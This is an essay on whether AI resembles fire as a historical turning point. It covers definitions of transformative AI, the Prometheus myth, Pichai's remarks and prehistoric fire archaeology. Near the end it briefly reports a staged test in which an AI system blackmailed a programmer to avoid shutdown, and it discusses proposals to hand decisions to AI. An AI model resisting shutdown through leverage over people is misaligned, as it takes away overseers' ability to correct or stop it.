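# Is AI like fire? The Prometheus analogy and the claim that transformative AI is a unique turning point

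## What makes a turning point, and what transformative AI means

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) to fire to convey how important it may become. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told the World Economic Forum in 2020 that AI is "more profound than fire or electricity". Others refer to the Greek myth in which Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humans, and present AI as a second such gift. In *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024) list technological turning points, starting with the control of fire and continuing with farming, the wheel, writing, the printing press, the steam engine, electricity and the internet. They ask whether AI will join the list. A turning point in this sense is a period after which human life follows a lastingly different course.

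People who compare AI to fire usually make three claims at once. They say that AI's effects will be as large as those of farming or industry, that these effects will come abruptly, and that no other transition, past or future, will match this one.

Each can hold without the others. The Industrial Revolution was enormous, but it took about a century in Britain alone, and farming had already changed human life on a comparable scale. The Black Death came abruptly and killed a large share of Europe's people within about five years. Plague had struck the Mediterranean before, though, and the epidemic left a far smaller mark than industry did on the six long-run measures of human well-being and power that Luke Muehlhauser charted in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. As for uniqueness, the theorist of history Zoltán Boldizsár Simon (2021), in *The Role of History in an Anthropocenic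 Knowledge Regime*, imagines a cat that gives birth to a purple kitten. There has never been one before, and nothing much follows from it. (Being first is also weaker than being unmatched, since a second purple kitten may come along.)

The three claims have long been made together. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the habit to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 took the rate at which coal output doubled and generalised it into a "Law of Acceleration" for technology. He later extended the law to thought, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. On such a curve, all three claims hold for the same period, because the last stretch brings the largest and fastest change and nothing comes after it.

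Fisher and Severini divide today's debate between "transformationalists", who hold that continued AI development will change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the two camps disagree mostly about history and how technology develops over the long term, and much less about AI itself. That seems right for the question of whether the change would be unique, which no test of an AI system could settle. It is less convincing for the question of how large the change would be, because that depends partly on what the systems can do, which people can test.

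### Transformative AI

The usual term for AI on this scale, "transformative AI", comes from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the rise of farming or the Industrial Revolution. He chose these comparisons by asking which developments in history had mattered most. Because two such changes had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300, he thought it a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented or impossible. His reasoning relies on precedents, so it supports the claim that the change would be large but, if anything, weakens the claim that it would be unique.

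Karnofsky knew that "comparable to" leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of this size.
- It can perform, for roughly what human workers cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages.
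- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The condition about jobs concerns only what a system can do, so a system could meet it before any transition had taken place. Karnofsky concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other. The jobs condition also covers only the work people did in 2016, so new occupations do not change it.

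AI could be transformative without having a humanlike mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means an intellect far beyond humans in nearly every domain. Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to be a more inclusive term. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, even if it lacked many other human abilities.

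Readers often underestimate how large a change must be to meet the definition. Muehlhauser wrote his note because, in his colleagues' experience, most people who encountered the phrase misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds like the "4th industrial revolution" of business and policy talk, which usually means something much smaller. His comparison was with the first industrial revolution, which changed his six measures more than the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the later industrial revolutions did. His chart omits the shift to farming only because most of it happened before written records.

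A footnote to the same note complicates the claim of suddenness. Open Philanthropy thought there was a decent chance that, within a few decades, developments in AI would make an effect on the scale of industrialisation more or less inevitable, but it did not necessarily expect people to feel that effect by then. Similarly, the outcome of industrialisation may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of its impact on the world still lay ahead. How fast a transition is therefore depends on whether it is measured by when its effects become inevitable or by when people feel them.

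The looser usage continues despite the correction. In *Beyond the AI Hype*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reviewed the term and found meanings ranging from effects AI already has to a change on the scale of industrialisation. It adopted a middle sense, "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", from the governance researcher Allan Dafoe.

### Levels of transformation

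Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, find all such definitions too vague about how radical a change must be and what would make it comparable to the Industrial Revolution. They argue that transformative changes are all practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. For example, abolishing electricity now would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale, and nobody can remove the knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon. They then add breadth, meaning how many parts of life a change reaches, and extremity, meaning how large it is for its period, to define three ascending levels of transformative change.

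| Level | What the change must be | Historical analogue | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly within one domain | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Widespread AI surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Also broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people operate by ordinary language, automated decision-making |
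| Radically transformative | Also extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most economically relevant tasks, or automate much of science |

The names of the levels can be confusing, because Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs at the top level. The middle level is for general-purpose technologies, which spread to most of the economy and prompt further inventions there. The first version of the paper, *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), had only these two levels, so it had no place for a technology like the nuclear bomb, which permanently changed relations between great powers but left most of the economy unchanged. A later version added the bottom level.

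Electricity is one level below farming and industry in this ranking, so AI could outdo electricity, as Pichai claims, and still fall short of Karnofsky's definition. The ranking does not include fire.

The scheme has limits, some of which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out. For simplicity, they treat breadth and extremity as rising together, which leaves no room for a change that is extreme but narrow. Also, no single technology clearly caused a transition at the scheme's highest level. The steam engine is a candidate for the Industrial Revolution, but historians disagree about how much it did alone, and these transitions seem to have come from clusters of technologies combined with other social changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI may itself be a cluster, since one underlying method yields language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. If so, AI should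 be compared with industrialisation as a whole, and comparing it with any one tool, including fire, may set too low a standard.

### Pivotal and influential times

A change can reach any of these levels without anyone noticing at the time. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but could not have known it. That person lived at a pivotal time, meaning one whose events shape the long future, but MacAskill denies that the time was influential. He measures influence by how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly, and people cannot direct resources at an opportunity they don't recognise.

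He also imagines the opposite case, in which someone in 1910 knew what Hitler would do, had the chance to discourage him from entering politics, and chose not to. By MacAskill's definition, that person was highly influential, although they changed nothing.

Knowledge can therefore be measured on the same scale as opportunity. If I have a 60% chance of making the right decision about some resources, and a later person would have an 80% chance, I should pass the resources on, even if doing so means giving up as much as a fifth of the value at stake. Influence also depends on a person's position. A farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic may live at the most important moment in history but have no access to the decisions that make it important. MacAskill developed the concept to help altruists decide between spending now and investing for later, and he ends up doubting that our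 time is the most influential of all.

The distinction is also useful outside that debate. If the outcome of industrialisation was settled by about 1810, the preceding decades were pivotal. Whether they were also influential depends on what people at the time could have understood about coal and steam, and what they could have done about it.

### Who draws the line

Historians usually name turning points afterwards. In the *Introduction* to *Turning Points in Historiography*, Wang and Iggers (2024, first printed in 2001) describe one as an event "seen in retrospect to have influenced the future course of development". The choice also depends on what the historian wants to explain. Geoffrey Barraclough wanted to explain how Europe came to dominate the world, so he chose the church-state conflict of 1076 to 1122 and the Scientific Revolution. He passed over the Renaissance, the Reformation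 and the French Revolution because he judged their effects regional. According to *From Ancient to Medieval Historical Thinking* (2024), the break between the ancient and medieval worlds was among the most firmly established turning points, yet there was no agreement on what happened, how or when.

Stearns, in *Periodization in Social History*, describes dividing the past into periods as deciding when one pattern ends and another begins. This is partly a practical matter, since it identifies the breaks that historians need to explain. It is also political. *Chronologics* (Mittler, Maissen and Monnet, 2022) opens with George Orwell's boyhood picture of history as a long scroll with thick black lines ruled across it, and argues that such lines are "never inert or innocent". The sequence of antiquity, Middle Ages and modernity is modelled on Europe, and colonial rule helped spread it to Africa,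 Asia and the Americas.

These doubts are more about the dates and boundaries of turning points than about the size of the change. Scholars can disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, or whether it deserves the name, without changing how much output grew afterward. AI raises a different difficulty, because people are calling it a turning point in advance, without the hindsight historians rely on.

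Simon thinks historians' habits are a problem. When something new appears, they look for its forerunners and fit it into a longer story of development, after which it no longer looks new. He contrasts this with the "epochal event", a sudden event that brings in a new order of things instead of growing out of the old one. He calls the result a disconnection, and reserves "discontinuity" for radical change within the existing order. Researchers who measure technology use "discontinuity" differently, for a jump in a trend, measured by the years of earlier progress it equals. In *The Transformation of Historical Time* (2019), Simon writes that his favourite example is the technological singularity, the anticipated creation of greater-than-human intelligence with consequences that humans could not grasp.

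His argument is clearest in an interview, Simon and Narita's *Runaway futures, technology and the collapse of understanding* (2020). A history is always the history of something, and readers must be able to recognise that subject throughout. If other-than-human beings superseded humans, no subject would last through the change, so nobody could tell a story in which the human past develops into what came next.

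If Simon is right, fire and farming can teach us little about AI of that kind. But he is describing how Western societies have come to imagine the future, and he says he is not advocating the views he describes. His condition is also much stricter than Karnofsky's, since AI could take over most of the jobs of 2016 while human beings remained the recognisable subject of their own history. An epochal event also doesn't have to be unique. Simon's *The Epochal Event* puts the singularity alongside mass extinction and the crossing of planetary boundaries, so AI would be one candidate among several.

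### Five features for comparing the cases

Size, speed, reversibility, foresight and uniqueness are common criteria for comparing AI with fire, farming, industry, electricity and nuclear weapons. Size covers both how broad a change is and how extreme it is. Speed depends on whether the measurement starts or ends at the invention, when the outcome became hard to avoid, or when most people felt it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could match electricity's effect in much less time because it uses information technology that already exists.

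Reversibility alone is a poor guide to a change's importance. The QWERTY keyboard, which dates from an 1878 typewriter patent, has proved almost impossible to replace, but very little depends on which layout people use.

Foresight concerns people's ability at the time to see the change and their separate ability to steer it. Warning signs would help with both, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether a radical transformation would have any, since it might arrive without lesser transformations coming first. Uniqueness has the least evidence of the five, because historians can compare AI only with past transitions, while the claim also covers all future ones.

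## The Prometheus myth and how it is applied to AI

Comparisons between AI and fire often draw more on the Greek myth of Prometheus than on the history of fire. Prometheus was a Titan, one of an older generation of gods, and Zeus, the king of the gods, punished him for stealing fire. People who apply the story to AI usually take fire to stand for powerful technology in general, with its benefits and dangers. But the ancient versions differ on what fire did for people, and in the three best-known ones the fire itself never hurts anyone.

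### Fire in the ancient sources

The oldest versions come from the poet Hesiod, who told the story twice around 700 BC. In his *Theogony*, Prometheus divides an ox between gods and mortals, hiding the meat inside the stomach and disguising the bones with fat. Zeus takes the bones and angrily denies people fire, so Prometheus steals it in a hollow fennel stalk. To punish humans for gaining fire, Zeus has Hephaestus, the god of craft, shape the first woman out of earth. He also chains Prometheus up and sends an eagle to eat his liver, which grows back every night.

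In *Works and Days*, Hesiod names the woman Pandora and gives her a jar. Prometheus has warned his brother Epimetheus never to accept a gift from Zeus, but Epimetheus accepts her and understands his mistake only afterwards. People had lived without toil or disease until Pandora opened the jar and let them out, leaving only Hope inside. Hesiod thus describes a turning point after which life gets worse. Fire is also not new to people in his account, since Zeus hides it from them and Prometheus steals it "again".

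*Prometheus Bound*, traditionally attributed to Aeschylus but now usually to an unknown playwright, tells nearly the opposite story. Humans begin in misery in sunless caves, and Zeus plans to destroy them and create a new race. Prometheus prevents this and gives humans fire, the "source of all arts". He also lists what he taught them, including house-building, carpentry, reading the stars, numbers, writing, harnessing animals, sailing, medicine and divination, several of which need no fire. Prometheus says that people were witless until he "endowed them with reason", which makes his gift closer to intelligence than to any tool. The classicist Gilbert Murray, in an introduction available from Project Gutenberg Canada, thought Aeschylus had turned some trivial stories into one of the world's great problem tragedies.

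In the play, Prometheus also stops people from foreseeing their doom by planting "blind hopes" in them, which the chorus calls a great benefit.

In Plato's *Protagoras*, humans need justice and reverence as well as fire to survive. Epimetheus hands out fur, hoofs, speed and strength to the animals and has nothing left for humans. To save them, Prometheus steals fire and the crafts of Hephaestus and Athena. People can now feed, clothe and house themselves, but wild beasts kill them because they live scattered. When they gather in cities for safety, they wrong one another and scatter again. Zeus fears that they will die out, so he sends Hermes to give them justice and reverence. Hermes asks whether to give these to a few experts, as with medicine, or to everybody. Zeus chooses everybody, because cities could not survive if only a few had them.

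Protagoras, the teacher who tells this story, uses it to explain why the Athenians take advice on carpentry only from carpenters but let every citizen speak about politics. His version also places the turning point after people get fire, when a separate gift lets them learn to live together and brings lasting change.

### From Frankenstein to Google

Mary Shelley subtitled her 1818 novel *Frankenstein* "The Modern Prometheus". The subtitle probably refers to another ancient version of the myth, in which Prometheus makes the first humans, since Victor Frankenstein creates a living being rather than giving people a tool. *'Artificial intelligence' myths have existed for centuries* suggests, based on this version, that the Greeks already thought of humans as a kind of artificial intelligence.

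Skidelsky (2024), in *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction*, contrasts Mary Shelley's novel with *Prometheus Unbound*, the verse drama her husband Percy published in 1820. Percy's Prometheus is an ideal revolutionary who rebels on humanity's behalf, and Skidelsky reads the drama as expressing a belief that science liberates. He reads the novel as a warning against that belief, and applies the warning to people now trying to build superintelligence. Frankenstein's creature resembles advanced AI more than fire does, because it acts on its own. But Skidelsky also mentions the theory that the creature turned violent because its maker hated it. If so, the novel is more about how Frankenstein treats the creature than about the danger of his knowledge.

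The theft of fire in the Prometheus myth has a parallel in Māori tradition, where the hero Māui tricks the goddess Mahuika out of her fire. Skidelsky's claim that Prometheus is a peculiarly Western myth with no equivalent elsewhere is therefore too strong, at least for this part of the story.

The economic historian David Landes applied the myth to industry in *The Unbound Prometheus* (1969), his history of technological change in Western Europe since 1750. Near the end he observes that Zeus punished both Prometheus and humankind but never took the fire back. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin later called their biography of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, *American Prometheus*. Writers have already applied the name to biology, industry and nuclear physics, which slightly weakens its use as an argument that AI is unique.

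Sundar Pichai's comparison of AI to fire, now the best known, doesn't mention the Prometheus myth. He first made it in public on 19 January 2018, at a San Francisco town hall organised by the technology site Recode and the broadcaster MSNBC. According to Vator, a technology news site, he called AI one of the most important things humanity is working on and added, "It's more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire." The journalist Kara Swisher objected that fire was "pretty good". Pichai replied, "But it kills people, too," and said that people had learned to harness fire but also had to overcome its downsides. Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018) reported the remark the next day, and MSNBC broadcast the interview on 26 January.

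His claim has grown since then. Five days after the town hall, he said at Davos that AI was "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on", quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). He repeated the comparison there in January 2020, in an interview reported in Bloomberg News' *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020). In April 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as ranking AI above fire, electricity "or anything that we've done in the past". By June 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he remembered originally calling AI the most profound technology that humanity "will ever work on". The 2018 remark was about the size of AI's impact, but the version he remembers makes AI unique by ranking it above every future technology as well.

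Pichai raised a good objection to his own claim on the podcast. Sports fans tend to think that the player they are watching is the greatest ever, and he wondered whether he was making the same mistake. After surgery, he had briefly thought anaesthesia must be the greatest invention of all. He kept to his claim anyway, arguing that AI is progressing quickly with no clear ceiling, can improve itself, and speeds up the creation of other things.

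Gizmodo (2018) raised a different objection, that the servers running AI need both electricity and fire. This is true, but it matters only if a technology's importance includes everything that later depends on it. In that case, fire's importance includes AI's, and AI can never overtake it. Pichai seems instead to use "more profound" to compare how much each technology changes the life people were already living. In this sense, a later technology can be more important than the ones it depends on. Industry, for example, could be more important than farming even though it needed farmers to feed its workers.

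### The analogy as an argument

Many people who compare AI to fire only want to convey that AI matters. To support a prediction, the comparison has to work as an argument, roughly like this:

- Fire was useful for almost everything, could do great harm, spread beyond the control of whoever introduced it, and was practically impossible to give up.
- Fire changed human life permanently and on a very large scale.
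- AI has the same four features.
- AI will therefore probably change human life on a similar scale.

Fire and AI are most alike in having many uses. Prometheus calls fire a teacher "in every art", and AI systems now drive cars and write software. But AI is general in a different way, because it can supply some of the knowledge a task requires, while potters and smiths who used fire still had to know their craft.

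The comparison is less exact on harm. In Hesiod, people suffer because Zeus retaliates, and in Plato because they cannot yet live together. Real fire kills, as Pichai said, but people can usually see it burning, while much of the harm from AI is harder to notice. *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in Caltech's student newspaper, The California Tech, calls AI today's Promethean fire and gives the example of a company's hiring system that counted membership of a women's chess club against applicants, who would have had no way of knowing.

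Whether AI spreads beyond its makers' control depends on how they release it. Anyone who has a copy of a published model can copy it again, just as one flame can light another without getting smaller. Companies can also keep a model on their own computers and sell access to it, or not release it at all. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that top AI companies were developing models that certain employees considered too powerful ever to release. The makers of AI can hold back particular systems, which Prometheus could not do once people had fire, but they have much less control over the methods. When Swisher asked in 2018 whether companies like Google should control something so important, Pichai replied that Chinese and European companies and many governments were developing AI too.

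As for the last feature, Landes was right that Zeus never took the fire back. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that nobody can remove the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, and the same is true of AI. But a society can switch off a particular system or ban a particular use, which is easier before much of the economy depends on it. AI is therefore likely to become hard to give up only if it first becomes as widely useful as its supporters expect, so this feature partly results from the large effect that people use the argument to predict.

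Even if AI had all four features, that would not show that it is a unique turning point. Electricity is general, dangerous, widespread and practically irreversible, yet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank it a level below farming and industry. The features may be necessary for a change as large as those two, but they are not sufficient. Features that AI shares with fire can hardly make it unique, and they give no reason to expect its effects to come abruptly.

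### How AI differs from the gift in the myth

People may expect sudden change because of the myth itself, in which one giver hands over fire in a single moment. Archaeologists place the real adoption of fire over an immensely long stretch of prehistory. AI has no single giver, since many companies, universities and governments have developed it over decades. A defender of the analogy can fairly reply that myths compress history and that the resemblance lies in the outcome. But someone who makes that reply can no longer use the myth as a reason to expect sudden change.

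In the myth, fire comes from outside humanity, whereas people build AI and train it largely on what other people have written and made. The California Tech essay calls AI a magnifying glass for society because it learns human biases along with everything else. Real fire arguably wasn't a gift from outside either, since people found it in nature and learned to control it, but the difference between the myth and AI still matters for responsibility. In Plato's version, Zeus sees that people have a dangerous craft but lack the ability to live together, so he gives them that ability. Nobody outside humanity will do the same for AI, so people will have to work out the rules and institutions themselves.

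The most important difference between fire and AI is that fire has no aims and makes no decisions. A person decides to light it, and after that, how it burns depends on fuel, air and heat. People are already letting AI systems make some decisions, and in November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much these systems should be allowed to decide.

The argument concerned Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mills reported that some of its employees expect people to give superintelligent systems authority over decisions, and think this would often be right if done safely. They reason that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it that authority becomes irrational or even unethical. They cite self-driving cars, which they say people ought to use once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers.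 Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had said that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should eventually go to AI, and that AI systems might lead research and give orders to humans. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Critics told Mills that this was a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, argued from Genesis that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but that they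 don't always welcome it. This is a useful correction, because it is easy to confuse predicting a handover with endorsing one.

Amodei rejected the report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He argued that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting. Castro notes that the executives may disagree less in practice than they appear to, since Altman's statements about human control resemble Amodei's.

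Amodei's distinction is close to the one Protagoras made between carpentry, which can be left to experts, and politics, which cannot. It works well for self-driving cars, but less well for another possibility Mills found in Amodei's writing, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on their own assessments of what is worth rewarding in people. Amodei suggested that the distribution could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is a central political question, however competently a system does it.

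These questions never came up about fire, because fire can't allocate income or supervise graduate students. One way supporters of the analogy can respond is to deny that AI is really different. A 2023 *60 Minutes* broadcast, transcribed by Rev, reported Pichai as saying that AI will be "as good or as evil as human nature allows", and the California Tech essay describes AI as having neither desire nor conscience. But the essay also describes an AI system that blackmailed a programmer to avoid being shut down. (This appears to be a test that Anthropic staged in 2025 with a fictional engineer.) Unlike a fire, the system chose a course of action that its developers did not want, whether or not it desired anything.

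A better response is that people can lose control of something that has no aims, such as a wildfire. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, because the systems that run the world will have become too complicated. That could happen without a formal handover or any AI wanting power. The similarity is real but covers only part of the problem, since a wildfire does not adapt to the people trying to put it out.

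Pichai's own reasons suggest that the difference makes AI more important than fire. He told Fridman that AI can "achieve things on its own", which fire cannot. This may well be the strongest case for a very large effect. But because it relies on a feature that fire lacks, it no longer depends on the analogy and has to be supported by evidence about what AI systems can do.

### Foresight and hindsight

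Adrienne Mayor, a classics scholar at Stanford, thinks that people who apply the myth to AI have concentrated on the wrong part of it. Her research covers artificial beings in Greek myth, including the bronze giant Talos (Stanford News, *Stanford researcher examines earliest concepts of artificial intelligence, robots in ancient myths*, 2019). In the World Economic Forum's *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI* (2018), she argues that the important contrast is between Prometheus, whose name means foresight, and his brother Epimetheus, whose name means hindsight. Prometheus warns against accepting Pandora as a gift, but Epimetheus is charmed by her and realises his error too late.

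On this reading, AI corresponds to Pandora. In Hesiod, Hephaestus makes her on Zeus's orders, so Mayor describes her as "made, not born" and likens her to an android sent on a mission. Mayor also reinterprets Hope, saying the Greeks usually associated it with an inability to look ahead. She compares technology leaders who promised great benefits from AI, such as Mark Zuckerberg, to Epimetheus, and counts Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates among the modern Prometheans because they warned about the risks.

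Mayor's comparison of AI to Pandora avoids the main weakness of the comparison with fire, because Pandora, unlike fire, acts. It also shifts the question from how large the change will be to whether people can see it coming and respond. But foresight plays a more complicated role in the ancient sources than in her account. In *Prometheus Bound*, Prometheus claims to know everything that will happen, but later admits that he did not expect so harsh a punishment. He also took away people's foresight of their doom and gave them blind hope instead, which the chorus approves of.

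Hesiod's Prometheus tells his brother to refuse anything that comes from Zeus, because Zeus is hostile. He doesn't predict what Pandora will do, and his brother doesn't need a prediction to follow the advice. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to look at the motives of the people offering it, which is probably easier than predicting what the technology will do.

Even good foresight would be harder to act on today than in the myth, where Epimetheus could have avoided the disaster by sending Pandora back. If one company or government rejected AI, others would continue to build it, so heeding a warning would require agreement among many companies and governments.

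## What the control of fire changed in human prehistory

Archaeologists distinguish at least three abilities that the myth reduces to a single theft: using fire that started naturally, keeping a fire alight, and making one from scratch. Lightning causes most wildfires, so people who depended on them had fire only in some seasons and could not predict when. Keeping a fire alight reduces that problem but takes fuel and constant attention. *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) suggests that groups would have needed a more complex division of labour to do it, with some members tending the fire instead of hunting or foraging. People who can make fire avoid most of these problems.

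Researchers also ask when fire use became "controlled" or "habitual". Sandgathe (2017), in *Identifying and Describing Pattern and Process*, points out that they need to define such terms first. Here, "habitual" means that fire was a regular part of how a population lived, so one well-tended campfire is evidence of controlled use but not of habitual use.

### Wonderwerk, Gesher Benot Ya'aqov and Barnham

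The oldest strong evidence of fire use comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. Archaeologists had already reported burnt bone, ash and heat-damaged stone there, in a layer about a million years old. In June 2026, Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, in *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, reported burnt bone from a deeper layer that formed between 1.79 and 1.07 million years ago. They examined the bones of small mammals that barn owls had eaten and coughed up in pellets. Thoroughly burnt bone glows red under blue light when viewed through a red filter, and strong heat changes how bone absorbs infrared light. Using both methods, they identified all 32 white and grey bones they tested from this layer as burnt.

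These bones lay about 30 metres from what was then the cave entrance, which Marin-Monfort and colleagues consider too far inside for a wildfire to reach. The same layer contained early stone handaxes. The team concludes that hominins (humans and their extinct relatives), most likely *Homo erectus*, carried fire in from outside and kept it going until it burnt out. The owl pellets would have burned well, and some of the team think people used them as kindling.

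Archaeologists disagree about how much this shows. Nick Ashton of the British Museum thought the evidence strong but noted the wide range of dates (Mehra, 2026, *Ancient human ancestors may have first used fire 1.79 million years ago*). Michael Chazan, one of the Wonderwerk researchers, is more confident. He told Archaeology that he was "very comfortable" with a date between 1.7 and 1.8 million years ago (*Traces of Homo erectus Fire Use Dated to 1.8 Million Years Ago*, 2026). Wil Roebroeks of Leiden University questioned the assumed distance from the entrance and said that any fire use there was "marginal rather than habitual" (*Early Humans May Have Used Fire 1.8 Million Years Ago*, Smithsonian magazine). The excavators hold a similar view of the extent of fire use, which they describe as opportunistic.

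Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a lakeside site in Israel, dates from about 780,000 years ago. Its excavators found evidence of repeated burning in the same places, which they interpret as hearths. Marin-Monfort and colleagues treat the site as the earliest evidence that people controlled fire, but Davis and colleagues list it among the early sites that are hard to interpret.

Evidence of making fire comes much later, from a clay pit at Barnham in Suffolk, England. On a land surface more than 400,000 years old, Davis and colleagues found a patch of reddened clay about 55 by 30 centimetres, four heat-shattered handaxes, and two small pieces of iron pyrite. Pyrite sparks when struck against flint, but it is very rare in the area. A collection of more than 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the region contained none. Davis and colleagues therefore think that people, probably early Neanderthals, brought it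 from elsewhere to light fires. Before this find, the oldest direct evidence of fire-making was a few dozen Neanderthal handaxes from France, about 50,000 years old, with wear marks like those that pyrite leaves.

The evidence for a hearth at Barnham is stronger than the evidence for fire-making. Neither piece of pyrite lay beside the reddened clay. One came from a part of the site about 45 metres away, where there were also many heated flints, and the other lay on the surface of the old soil and may have moved. The argument for fire-making depends mainly on how rare pyrite is locally. Still, fire-making seems the most likely reason to carry pyrite to a place where people repeatedly lit fires.

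### Telling a hearth from a wildfire

Burnt material at an open-air site can easily mislead archaeologists because almost any such site will have burned naturally at some time, as Sandgathe points out in a paper reported by New Hampshire Public Radio (2017). At Chesowanja in Kenya, for example, lumps of baked clay about 1.4 million years old lay among stone tools and animal bones. Gowlett acknowledges in *The discovery of fire by humans* (2016) that the clay could have come from a natural fire next to the site.

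It took the Barnham team four years to rule out wildfire, according to the Natural History Museum's *Groundbreaking discovery shows humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier*. They used four tests:

- Under the microscope, the red colour came from haematite, a mineral that forms when iron-rich sediment is hot enough. It had formed in place, and samples from beside the patch showed no heating.
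- Heating also creates fine magnetic minerals. The team heated local clay in a laboratory, and the closest match to the patch came after at least 12 heatings of four hours each, at 400 or 600 °C.
- Burning wood releases compounds called polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons. The lighter ones travel far and dominate after wildfires, while the heavier ones tend to stay near the flames. Only the reddened patch had more heavy than light ones.
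- Infrared analysis showed that some of the sediment had reached more than 750 °C.

The case for a hearth relies on three things together: a small area, repeated fires and chemical traces unlike those of the region's wildfires. High temperatures alone would not rule out a natural fire, since a burning tree stump can heat one spot intensely. The patch was less magnetic than the laboratory samples, perhaps because unheated clay had mixed with it, so Davis and colleagues don't claim that there were exactly 12 fires.

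A lack of traces of fire is weak evidence that people had no fire. Even at Barnham there was no ash, hardly any charcoal and no burnt bone near the hearth, probably because wind and rain removed the ash and charcoal and the soil dissolved the bone. *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* (Sorensen, Claude and Soressi, 2018) explains that fire-making kits rarely survive because pyrite decays in humid air. The infrared test used on the Wonderwerk bones cannot reliably detect heating below about 537 °C. In *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)* (2022), Stepka, Azuri and colleagues report chemical signs of fire at an Israeli site where excavators had seen none. Other old sites may well contain traces that nobody has looked for.

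A lack of fire traces is stronger evidence that people didn't use fire where such traces should have survived. *On the earliest evidence for habitual use of fire in Europe* (Roebroeks and Villa, 2011) reviewed the European sites and concluded that hominins settled the cold north without habitually using fire, which became a significant part of their lives only from about 400,000 to 300,000 years ago. One example is Happisburgh in England, where people lived about 800,000 years ago. Roebroeks told the University of Colorado Boulder that it was difficult to imagine people occupying very cold climates without fire, "yet this seems to be the case".

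In *Did humans colonize the northern latitudes without fire?*, the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks highlights Roebroeks and Villa's discussion of Arago in France and Gran Dolina in Spain, two sites with long sequences of layers where regular fires should have left traces. He also notes that they do not deny that some early humans used fire. But *Fire in Neandertal Adaptations in Western Europe* criticises Roebroeks and Villa for not counting what proportion of sites, or of layers within a site, have any evidence of fire. Without those proportions, a site with fire in one layer out of ten can look much like a site with fire in all of them.

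### The cooking hypothesis

The claim that fire transformed human beings themselves, and not only how they lived, comes largely from the cooking hypothesis of Richard Wrangham, a biological anthropologist at Harvard. Wrangham and Carmody, in *Human adaptation to the control of fire*, connect fire with human anatomy, life history, behaviour and cognition. The central argument has four steps:

1. Cooking makes more of the energy in food available and reduces the work of chewing and digesting it.
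2. Hominins who regularly ate cooked food no longer needed such large teeth, strong jaws and long guts, so natural selection made these smaller over many generations.
3. Smaller guts use less energy, which leaves more for the brain, an organ that needs a great deal.
4. Larger brains could therefore evolve.

Wrangham connects these changes with *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.9 million years ago and had much smaller teeth and jaws than earlier hominins. He also points to people's present dependence on cooking, writing in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic* (2017) that, on current evidence, *Homo sapiens* could not survive on raw wild foods. If so, our ancestors must have come to depend on fire at some point, and the dispute is about when.

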